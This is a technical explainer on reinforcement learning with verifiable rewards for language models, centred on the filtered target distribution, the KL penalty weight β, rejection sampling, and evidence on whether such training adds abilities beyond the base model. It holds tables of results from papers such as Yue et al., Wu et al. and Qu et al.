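The link to J comes from writing out how far a policy is from this distribution. For a single output,

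log[π / p_β] = log[π / π₀] − v/β + log Z_β.

Averaging both sides over outputs drawn from π gives

KL(π‖p_β) = KL(π‖π₀) − E[v]/β + log Z_β = log Z_β − J(π)/β.

Z_β does not depend on π, so any change to π that raises J lowers KL(π‖p_β), and vice versa. The highest possible J is β·log Z_β, and only π = p_β reaches it. The same equation holds for the policies that a given network can represent, so the one with the highest J also has the smallest KL(π‖p_β), although it may be far from p_β. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) proves the equivalence for any reward, binary or not.

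As β shrinks, e^(1/β) grows without bound and the tilted distribution approaches p*. In the five-output example, rejected outputs have a total probability of 27% at β = 1, 12% at β = 0.5, 0.7% at β = 0.2 and 0.005% at β = 0.1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this convergence using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here that distance equals the total probability of rejected outputs under the tilted distribution.

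Setting β to 0 restores the tie among fully accepted policies. With a small positive β, p* ranks only slightly above all other fully accepted policies. In the example, J is 1 − 0.69β for p* and 1 − 2.30β for the policy that always gives the first answer. At β = 0.001 the difference is 0.0016, which equals the gain from raising a policy's acceptance rate by 0.16 percentage points. A penalty this small favours the base model's proportions so weakly that small gains in accuracy outweigh it, which is one reason real training tends to miss p*.

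The derivation assumes that the reward is the plain verdict. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what this does to the optimum. If the current policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and each round of GRPO aims at a tilted distribution with an effective penalty weight of

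β·√(p(1−p)).

The effective weight is half of β for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and a tenth of β at a success rate of 1% or 99%. The penalty is therefore weakest on the hardest and easiest prompts. For a base model that succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.5, the plain objective has its optimum at a success rate of 45%. The first round of GRPO has its optimum at 98.9%, because the effective weight is only 0.15. Mroueh proves that repeated rounds lead to a success rate above the base model's, assuming each round reaches its exact optimum without clipping. In every round, that optimum keeps the base model's proportions among accepted outputs.

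### What a value of β means

Write μ for the target acceptance rate, the probability that the verifier accepts an output drawn from the tilted distribution. The accepted outputs have a total weight of Z·e^(1/β) and the rejected ones 1 − Z, so

μ = Z·e^(1/β) / (1 − Z + Z·e^(1/β)).

The relation is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection:

μ/(1−μ) = e^(1/β) · Z/(1−Z).

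The KL-penalised objective thus multiplies the base model's odds of success by e^(1/β). Solving for β gives the weight needed to reach a chosen acceptance rate:

β = 1 / [ln(μ/(1−μ)) + ln((1−Z)/Z)].

The divergence from the base model at that point is

KL(p_β‖π₀) = μ·ln(μ/Z) + (1−μ)·ln((1−μ)/(1−Z)),

which rises to −ln Z, the value for p*, as μ approaches 1.

Dymetman uses these formulas to show that a value of β means little on its own. Suppose a developer wants the verifier to accept 90% of outputs. If the base model succeeds 10% of the time, the two logarithms are both ln 9, about 2.2, and β must be 1/4.4. If the base model succeeds half the time, the second logarithm is zero and β doubles. If the base model already succeeds 90% of the time, the optimum should stay at the base model, which requires an infinitely strong penalty.

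| Base acceptance rate Z | β needed for μ = 0.9 | KL from base at μ = 0.9 | KL from base for p* | μ if β is fixed at 0.455 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 90% |
| 0.9 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 | 98.8% |

In the last column, the same β gives a target success rate of 50% for a weak base model and almost 99% for a strong one. Two experiments with equal β but different base models therefore have different targets as well as different starting points. Both also vary across prompts within a single run, because a training set contains prompts with very different acceptance rates.

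Dymetman suggests choosing μ instead, estimating Z by running the verifier on a batch of the base model's outputs, and calculating β from μ and Z. This gives developers a setting they can interpret, though on hard prompts it takes many samples to estimate Z well.

At the values of β in common use, the tilted distribution is nearly identical to p*. *DeepSeek-R1* uses β = 0.001, which multiplies the odds of success by e^1000, a number with 435 digits. Even β = 0.1, the strongest penalty Kruszewski and colleagues used in their runs, multiplies the odds by about 22,000. With that penalty, a prompt that the base model solves 1% of the time has a target acceptance rate of 99.6%, and the rate falls to 69% only when the base model succeeds once in 10,000 tries. If a model trained with such a penalty still fails often on its training prompts, it is probably because training did not reach the optimum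 or the network could not represent it, since the penalty is rarely the cause.

### Distributions that resemble it

Several other distributions favour accepted outputs and are easy to mistake for p*. The table compares them on the five-output example, with probabilities rounded to two decimals.

| Distribution | Probabilities of the five outputs | Accepted | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
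| Filtered target p* | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.18, 0.39, 0.32, 0.06, 0.06 | 88% | 0.33 |
| Best of 4 | 0.19, 0.41, 0.34, 0.03, 0.03 | 94% | 0.46 |
| Uniform over accepted outputs | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.75 |
| One memorised answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. With a binary verifier, it returns an accepted output if there is one and a rejected output otherwise. Its acceptance rate is therefore the base model's pass@n, 1 − (1−Z)^n. If it breaks ties at random, it preserves the base model's relative probabilities among accepted outputs and among rejected ones.

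For a single prompt, best-of-n gives exactly a tilted distribution. Best of 4 at Z = 0.5 matches β = 0.37. The matching β depends on Z, so the same β does not match best of 4 across prompts. At Z = 0.1, best of 4 succeeds 34% of the time, while the tilted distribution with β = 0.37 succeeds 62.5% of the time. Breaking ties by another rule, such as choosing the shortest accepted output, would also change the proportions.

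A uniform distribution over correct outputs gives them all the same probability, however unnatural they are. This is close to p* when there are only three possible answers, but very different for programs, because anyone can pad a working program with irrelevant comments in an astronomical number of ways. Nearly all accepted programs up to a given length are padded, so a uniform distribution would almost always return a padded one. p* stays on programs that resemble human code because it keeps the base model's proportions.

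The uniform distribution is a more reasonable goal when it covers distinct methods instead of distinct texts. Yuan and colleagues took a step toward this by keeping one solution for each list of equations. Whether p* is the better goal depends on whether the base model's preferences among correct answers are worth keeping. The proof that p* is optimal doesn't show whether they are, because it uses the base model as its standard.

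A policy that has memorised one correct answer per prompt earns the same reward as p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that a full distribution is still useful. The spread of a model's answers carries information about its uncertainty, and some methods improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. A model that always gives the same answer provides no such information and gains nothing from repeated sampling.

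Blocking forbidden tokens during generation also guarantees that a constraint holds, but it doesn't generally produce p*. Suppose every output has two tokens and the verifier rejects any output that contains "bad". The base model starts with A or B with equal probability. The next token is "bad" 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Accepted outputs that start with A therefore have a total probability of 0.05, and those that start with B have 0.45. After filtering, 10% of outputs start with A and 90% start with B. Blocking "bad" during generation changes only the second token, so half of the outputs still start with A.

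The filtered target lowers the probability of A because A usually leads to a rejected output. Kim and colleagues give the example of removing texts that contain the word "malaria". In p*, sentences about mosquitoes and the risk of disease become less likely from their first words on. A program that only blocks "malaria" lets the model write such a sentence and then forces a different ending. To sample from p* one token at a time, a model would therefore have to estimate, at each step, how likely each next token is to lead to an accepted output.

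### Drawing from p* by rejection

Although p* is hard to sample from token by token, a simple procedure samples from it exactly. It draws outputs from the base model until the verifier accepts one, then returns that output.

To return a particular accepted output y on try t, the procedure must fail t − 1 times and then draw y. The probability of this is (1−Z)^(t−1)·π₀(y|x). Adding up over all values of t gives

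π₀(y|x)·[1 + (1−Z) + (1−Z)² + …] = π₀(y|x)/Z,

which is p*(y|x). The procedure needs no training and no value for Z.

The average number of tries is 1/Z, which equals e raised to the power KL(p*‖π₀), so it grows exponentially with the divergence of p* from the base model. The average is 2 tries at an acceptance rate Z of 50%, 10 at 10% and 100 at 1%. Individual runs vary widely, and at 1% about one in 20 takes more than 300 tries. Limiting the number of tries would turn the method into best-of-n, with a chance of returning a rejected output.

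The sampler can start from a trained policy to save time, but its accepted outputs then follow the distribution of the filtered policy instead of the filtered base model. In Dymetman's five-output example, one policy has probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01). The verifier accepts 98% of its outputs, so sampling takes about 1.02 tries on average instead of 2. After filtering, however, the third output comes up 90% of the time, compared with 36% under p*, because filtering does not restore the proportions among accepted outputs that training has changed.

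Kim and colleagues prove an identity that splits a policy's divergence from p* into these two parts. If π′ is the policy π after filtering, then

KL(p*‖π) = KL(p*‖π′) − log(acceptance rate of π).

For the policy above, the total is 0.91, with 0.02 from rejected outputs and 0.89 from the wrong proportions among accepted ones. Kim and colleagues use the identity to design GUARD, which trains a policy to lower KL(p*‖π) and then filters its outputs. Since neither part can exceed the total, lowering the total limits both the distortion and the number of tries. They report that GUARD needs far fewer tries than filtering the base model and stays close to p*.

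Exact sampling requires a working verifier whenever the model is used. A Lean checker or a Sudoku program can check answers to new problems, but an answer key covers only questions someone has already solved. Training reduces the number of samples needed, and it may also teach the model to produce some of what the verifier rewards on prompts where no verifier exists.

Filter-and-fine-tune methods also use rejection. They train on the accepted outputs in a batch from the base model, which are exact samples from p*. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this fine-tuning follows the gradient that lowers KL(p*‖π), up to a factor of 1/Z for each prompt. That factor affects the balance between prompts. If developers draw 100 outputs per prompt and keep every accepted one, a prompt with a 90% acceptance rate contributes about 90 training examples, while one with a 1% rate contributes about one. The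 examples for each prompt follow p*, but easy prompts dominate the training set unless developers reweight it.

### From controlled text generation to verifiers

The filtered target predates RLVR and comes from research on controlled text generation, where the goal is to make a language model's outputs meet a requirement, such as a topic or tone. Researchers had tried reinforcement learning for this and found that models often earned a high reward with repetitive or incoherent text.

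In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) defined their target as the distribution that meets their requirements while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the original model, GPT-2. Some requirements applied to every text, such as being about sport. Others applied to the whole collection, such as having half of the texts mention a woman. In both cases, a classical theorem from information geometry gives a unique closest distribution. When every text has to pass a yes-or-no test, that distribution is p*, the base model with the failing texts removed.

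Ordinary RLVR has no equivalent of a requirement on the whole collection of outputs, such as that half of them mention a woman, because a verifier checks each output separately.

Two papers from 2022 connected this work to the KL-penalised objective, by then standard in RLHF. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The tilted distribution is then the posterior, the belief updated on that evidence. For a yes-or-no requirement, such as a chatbot that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues define the target directly as the filtered base model. A month later, *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching* proved the equivalence derived above and described β as a parameter "without a clear meaning".

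In the Bayesian reading, β sets the strength of the update, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses the safety of models trained to predict text. A large β corresponds to weak evidence that shifts the prior only a little. As β approaches 0, the evidence becomes certain, and conditioning on it is the same as filtering. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of steps, and notes that the mathematics is the standard argument behind variational inference, a common method for approximating posteriors.

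Korbak and colleagues conclude from this view that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate problems. Training may work well but approximate a bad target because the verifier accepts wrong answers, or it may miss the good target that a perfect verifier gives. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing settings such as β. Dymetman's formula for μ later partly solved this problem for binary rewards.

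In 2024, Kim and colleagues built their work on guaranteed generation around p*, which they called the "gold model". Their tests still came from controlled generation. One required the text to contain particular strings, and another required a story with a negative opening to end happily.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski et al., ICLR 2026) extended the filtered target to reasoning. Kruszewski and colleagues replaced the fixed requirement with a verifier whose verdict depends on the prompt, so that each problem has its own filtered target, and tested the idea on proofs in Lean. They credit the target to the earlier papers. Their additions include a proof that the tilted distribution of RLVR tends to p*, and a family of training objectives that aim at p* directly.

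Dymetman co-authored most of the papers in this line, many of them at Naver Labs Europe. Mroueh, at IBM, derives the same reweighting of the base model from GRPO, so the mathematics does not depend on the Naver group. The view that RLVR should aim for p* is more specific to that group, and it rests on the judgement that the base model's proportions among correct answers are worth preserving.

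## Which outputs the filtered target can contain

For a prompt x, the support of the filtered target p* (the set of outputs with probability above zero) is the part of the base model's support that the verifier accepts. In symbols, p*(y|x) > 0 exactly when π₀(y|x) > 0 and v(y,x) = 1.

Filtering with the verifier removes wrong answers and any correct ones the verifier rejects. It keeps lucky guesses, such as a correct AIME answer given without working.

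The base model's condition seems to confine p* to what the model already knows. In fact it excludes almost nothing.

### Exact support

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets a probability above zero. Every finite output that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*.

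That probability can be extremely small. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens assigns a particular 1,000-token proof a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Because this is above zero, even the untrained network has a filtered target for every theorem with a proof that fits the length limit, and that target produces a valid proof every time. We therefore learn almost nothing about how good the base model is from the existence of p*.

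Sampling settings can give some outputs a probability of exactly 0. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%, and gives the rest a probability of 0. If a proof needs an excluded token at any step, the sampler can never produce that proof. For this reason, Wu and colleagues define a success rate for a model together with its sampling settings.

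### Practical support

In practice, it matters which problems a model solves within a realistic number of samples. Wu and colleagues count a problem as solved if at least one of n sampled outputs passes, so the chance of solving it is the model's pass@n.

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.001 per sample, 256 samples will all fail 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77), making the problem look unsolvable even though the model can solve it. If all n samples fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, or about 3/n for large n.

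| Samples, all failed | Chance of this at a success rate of 0.001 | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 31% |
| 128 | 88% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% | 0.037% |

A model can still solve some of the problems that researchers often call unsolvable after 128 failures. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed to solve in 128 attempts. When they sampled the same model again, 0.57% of its attempts succeeded, and it solved 7.4% of the problems within 16 tries.

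Problems near the limit of what a model can solve also move between solved and unsolved by chance. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,024 maths prompts and drew 64 samples per prompt to test which it could solve. In one set of runs, an average of 120 prompts went from unsolved to solved over a short stretch of training, while 116 went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes reflect learning and forgetting, but the similar counts suggest that many are due to chance.

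On tasks with short answers, a large sampling budget can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 8,192 guesses almost always include the right answer. A sensible budget for predicting what training can do is the number of samples that training will draw. *TailSFT* (2026) measures a starting model using pass@k, with k comparable to the sampling budget of the reinforcement learning that follows.

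Practical support usually refers to the problems a model solves rather than the exact texts it writes, because a model almost never writes the same 5,000-token solution twice, even if it solves the problem half the time. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) distinguishes coverage of whole outputs from coverage of answers, and notes that the latter, which is weaker, is enough for best-of-n sampling when only the final answer matters. However, counting solved problems doesn't show whether a model has lost methods, since a problem still counts as solved when only one method remains.

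### How filtering treats a rare proof

Filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1/Z. Suppose the base model proves a theorem 2% of the time, so Z = 0.02, and one unusual proof has a probability of 10⁻⁹. Filtering multiplies this by 50, to 5×10⁻⁸. The proof would still appear, on average, only once in every 20 million correct proofs sampled from p*.

Now suppose the verifier accepts only that proof. The proof's probability under the base model is the same, but Z is 10⁻⁹ and the multiplier is a billion, so p* produces the proof every time.

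The filtered target therefore solves every prompt with Z above zero on the first try, however unlikely the base model was to solve it. But it preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, so a proof that was a million times less likely than the textbook one remains so. The tilted distribution also preserves the ranking of correct answers, and Wu and colleagues prove that its pass@k is at least as high as the base model's for every k.

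A developer could get the unusual proof from p* by making the verifier also reject every proof that uses the textbook method. Z would then shrink, and the multiplier for the remaining proofs would grow.

### What sampling never shows

Training has to find accepted outputs by sampling, and at Z = 10⁻⁹ the first success takes a billion samples on average. If a run visits a prompt 1,000 times and draws 16 outputs each time, and the policy doesn't improve on that prompt in the meantime, the chance of at least one success is about 1 in 60,000. Until a success occurs, the prompt gives GRPO no learning signal.

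Two theoretical results suggest that the need for so many samples is hard to avoid. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, when the KL penalty is weak, the number of samples any algorithm needs in its setting grows with how much more probable the best policy makes its outputs than the base model does. For p*, that ratio is 1/Z. The alternative, a brute-force search over model parameters, takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

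In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a simplified model where each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens and training adjusts only a final linear layer. If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α, the number of verdicts needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does little better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with N. If the checker instead reports after each token whether the answer is right so far, the number of checks grows only in proportion to N. Similarly, a combination lock with six ten-digit dials can take a million tries to open, but at most 60 if each dial clicks at the right digit.

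In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how likely a model must be to produce an output before reinforcement learning can teach it. They rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5%, learned to produce it after some 40 steps without progress, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. The two models also differ in size and generation, so the result doesn't establish a threshold. But reinforcement learning succeeded quickly when a model was fine-tuned on the quotation beforehand, and failed when the quotation was first trained out of it.

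Training can still make progress on a prompt the model never solves at first, because what matters is the current policy's success rate, which learning from other prompts can raise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with arithmetic in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and 128 samples usually include no correct solution. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the probability of solving the problem to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

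In one experiment, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, such as arithmetic in a cipher, and were then tested on chains of two to five operations. The base models had failed some of these chained problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, with an average success rate of about 60%.

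### Ways to get a first success

Developers can help a model reach its first success by changing the prompts, the base model, the verifier or the way they sample. Only some of these changes alter p* for the original prompt.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on p* for the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easier variants | The set of training prompts | None |
| Hints or partial solutions | The prompt, during training | None, but the hinted prompt has its own p* |
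| Demonstrations from people or a stronger model | The base model | A new Z and new proportions among correct answers |
| Partial credit | The verifier | Replaces p* with a target that also favours near misses |
| Search | How outputs are found | None |

**Easier variants.** Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this remedy in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never found a correct path. Its reward stayed at zero under all four training algorithms they tried, including three designed to help when rewards are scarce. One of these three, VinePPO, samples extra continuations from each intermediate step to find out which steps helped. No continuation succeeded, so VinePPO gave every step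 the same value.

When Prakash and Buvanesh made half of the training set smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, ordinary training reached about 85% on the large graphs. Training on the small graphs alone reached about 65%. Other easy graphs didn't help, because an easier variant has to require the same procedure as the hard problem. On graphs with only two branches, the model learned to try two and then answer. On graphs with paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

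Qu and colleagues found that easy problems can even do harm. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 of their hard maths problems, with various additions. The first two columns show results on the hard problems, and the last shows results on a separate competition.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| RLVR on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
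| The same, plus 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| The same, plus about 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| RLVR on hard problems, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |

Adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training improves what already earns reward and worsens everything else. They chose the easy problems by success rate, whereas Prakash and Buvanesh's small graphs were miniature versions of the task. In a separate test with two problems, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, and an unrelated one slowed it.

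A related approach is to have a model write the easier problems. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined the most helpful easier problem for each of 100 hard competition questions. Most of these easier problems used smaller numbers or simpler constraints, and very few taught a mathematical trick.

**Hints.** Qu and colleagues create hinted prompts by adding the opening of a human-written solution and telling the model to continue from it. They choose the shortest opening that leads the base model to at least one success, and train on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted prompts. They test the model without hints. Compared with RLVR on the hard problems alone, this raised pass@16 from 32.9% to 42.5%, but pass@1 only from 13.6% to 15.5%. Most of the improvement in pass@1 over the base model came from RLVR without hints, which was possible because these problems had low but nonzero success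 rates.

Hints work only if what the model learns with them carries over to the prompt without hints. Qu and colleagues tested this by telling the model not to restate or revisit any part of the hint. It then solved more hinted problems but did worse without hints. They conclude that going back over the hinted steps helps the model learn to reach them unaided.

Another method is to delete the hint before the update, as *STaR* did. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, does this with hints from an expert model. The accepted outputs all belong to p* for the original question, but their proportions are those of the hinted model. For a large model's hardest problems, *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gradual version that reveals less of the solution as training goes on.

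Fine-tuning on worked solutions before RLVR creates a new base model. A proof that had a probability of 10⁻⁹ might now have a probability of 10⁻², so ordinary sampling can find it. The new filtered target p* also takes on the style and habits of the demonstrations, because it keeps the new base model's relative probabilities of correct outputs.

The results of fine-tuning on solutions depend heavily on whose solutions they are. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large maths dataset and drew 256 samples per question on Minerva, a set of 272 science and maths questions. The fine-tuned model solved 28 questions that the original had not, but failed on 18 that the original had solved. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on human solutions to their hard problems, and pass@1 on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. They attribute the drop to imitating a style of reasoning that differs from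 the model's own, which disrupts what the model already does well. However, they suggest that a model may still need to train on solutions when it lacks the knowledge a problem requires, because a hint may not be enough.

**Partial credit** changes the verifier, and it can work well as a temporary measure. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses programming puzzles based on a 2010 browser game, written in an invented syntax so that no model could have seen it. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved nothing in 128 tries, and training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

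Sun and colleagues then continued training that model with the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles within the sampling budget. The first stage had in effect supplied a new base model with a Z just high enough for sampling to find a success. All the puzzles in the family can be solved with a similar strategy, so a single discovery helped far more than it would have in a mixed set of problems.

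Search is a smarter way to find accepted outputs than drawing complete attempts from scratch. For example, Go-Explore, a method from game-playing research, returns to promising positions it has already reached and explores from there. Any correct output that search finds was already in the exact support of p*, and training on it can bring it into practical support.

Recognising a promising position is difficult. A proof assistant can help by checking each step of a proof as the model writes it, although a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion. An answer checker can't help in this way because it checks only the final answer.

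Zhu and colleagues found that failed attempts at prompts the model later solved tended to show more uncertainty in their opening tokens. Their method, NAPO, penalises failures with uncertain openings more strongly than other failures, on the theory that the model is easiest to redirect where it is unsure. This lets GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt fails. NAPO raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, or about three and two extra problems out of 30.

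## Does training on verified rewards only sharpen what the base model can do?

Many researchers think that RLVR gives a language model no new abilities. In their view it only sharpens the base model, meaning that correct answers the model used to produce occasionally become frequent. The argument has three premises:

1. The filtered target p* contains nothing outside the base model's support.
2. RLVR moves the policy towards p*.
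3. A problem that the base model can't solve within a large number of samples is beyond its ability.

Staying within the base model's support does not by itself mean that a model trained with RLVR can solve only what its base model could already solve in practice, because "support" has two meanings. p* stays within exact support, which covers nearly every text the model could write. Practical support covers only the outputs likely to appear within a sampling budget, and is much smaller. Since p* gives probability only to accepted outputs, a policy that reached it would solve many problems that the base model fails in a million attempts.

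*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of samples. Hardly any problem with a short enough solution meets that condition, because the base model gives almost every short output a nonzero probability. Under this definition, training could turn a one-in-a-billion success into a reliable one without counting as expansion. Testing whether RLVR adds abilities therefore requires experiments with stated sampling budgets.

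### More tries for the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for sharpening. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions and counted a problem as solved if any of k samples passed. Their maths models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions the same sampling settings and the same prompt, without worked examples. They ran similar comparisons on code and on maths problems with images.

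With one sample per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples per problem. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved with one sample (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 samples (pass@256) fell steadily.

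The curves can cross because pass@k is an average over problems. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and training raises seven of them to 60% but lowers the other three to zero. Pass@1 then rises from 2% to 42%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 70%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern after training, with more problems at success rates near 100% but also more at zero. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

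Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to test whether the base model would be unlikely to produce the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text, so a low perplexity means that the text is typical of the model. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own outputs. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

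The perplexity test is weak evidence for that conclusion. It covers two AIME problems, with 16 outputs from each model per problem. Perplexity also averages over the whole text, so a single rare step hardly changes it. If a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20, replacing one typical token with a one-in-a-million token raises it only to about 1.22. The solution would still look typical overall, even though the base model would almost never take that step.

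Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, which fine-tunes a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model on pass@k at every k. They conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR can't. However, DeepSeek-R1 developed much of its own reasoning through RLVR on a far larger base model. The comparison shows that a small model can learn from a stronger one, but not where the stronger model's abilities came from.

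### Problems gained and problems lost

An average score can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. In one comparison on LiveBench, a general benchmark, the starting model and the trained model each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. Wu and colleagues therefore compared results question by question. They call a question gained if only the trained model solved it and lost if only the starting model did. Their questions covered maths, science, code, general facts and puzzles, and they drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples for each.

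| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was trained in an unusually long RLVR run, gained 48 and lost 175. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a question about once per sampling budget will miss it in more than a third of repeated tests. But chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it can't explain a split of 48 to 175. It could easily explain Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 16 gains and 23 losses.

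The starting model also affects how much training can add. ProRL's starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, leaving 841 unsolved. That model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had learned from the outputs of a model trained with RLVR.

Whether ProRL keeps its lead over its starting model as attempts increase depends on the task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved them all. On a task about counting legs, ProRL was ahead 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting model was ahead 40% to 30% with 1,024. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

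Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with the GRPO variant DAPO. The scores on Minerva show the trade-off between accuracy and coverage:

| Model | One sample | 256 samples | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 63.2% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% | 66.9% | 28 | 18 |
| DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% | 12 | 34 |

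Across six maths benchmarks, DAPO caused a net loss of solved questions on four and a net gain on two, while fine-tuning never caused a net loss. This shows that the same starting model could have been trained to solve a broader range of questions. The comparison is uneven, though, because fine-tuning learns from worked solutions, while DAPO learns only from whether the model's own attempts are correct.

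### How close training gets to p*

The lost problems are evidence against the premise that RLVR leads to p*. A policy that reached p*, or even the tilted distribution, would never have a lower pass@k than the base model. In the run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@1 on the training problems ended at 42.5%, although p* would score 100% on every problem the base model can solve at all. They also compared six RLVR algorithms by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap exceeded 40 points for all six, and the best algorithm beat GRPO by only 1.3 points.

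Many recipes don't have p* as their target. Those that drop the KL penalty don't reward keeping the base model's proportions, and a small penalty may not be enough to preserve them. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If each stage of training reached its exact optimum, these resets would not change the relative probabilities of correct answers, because every stage would preserve them. Real training distorts these probabilities, and a reset makes the distorted policy the reference for the next stage.

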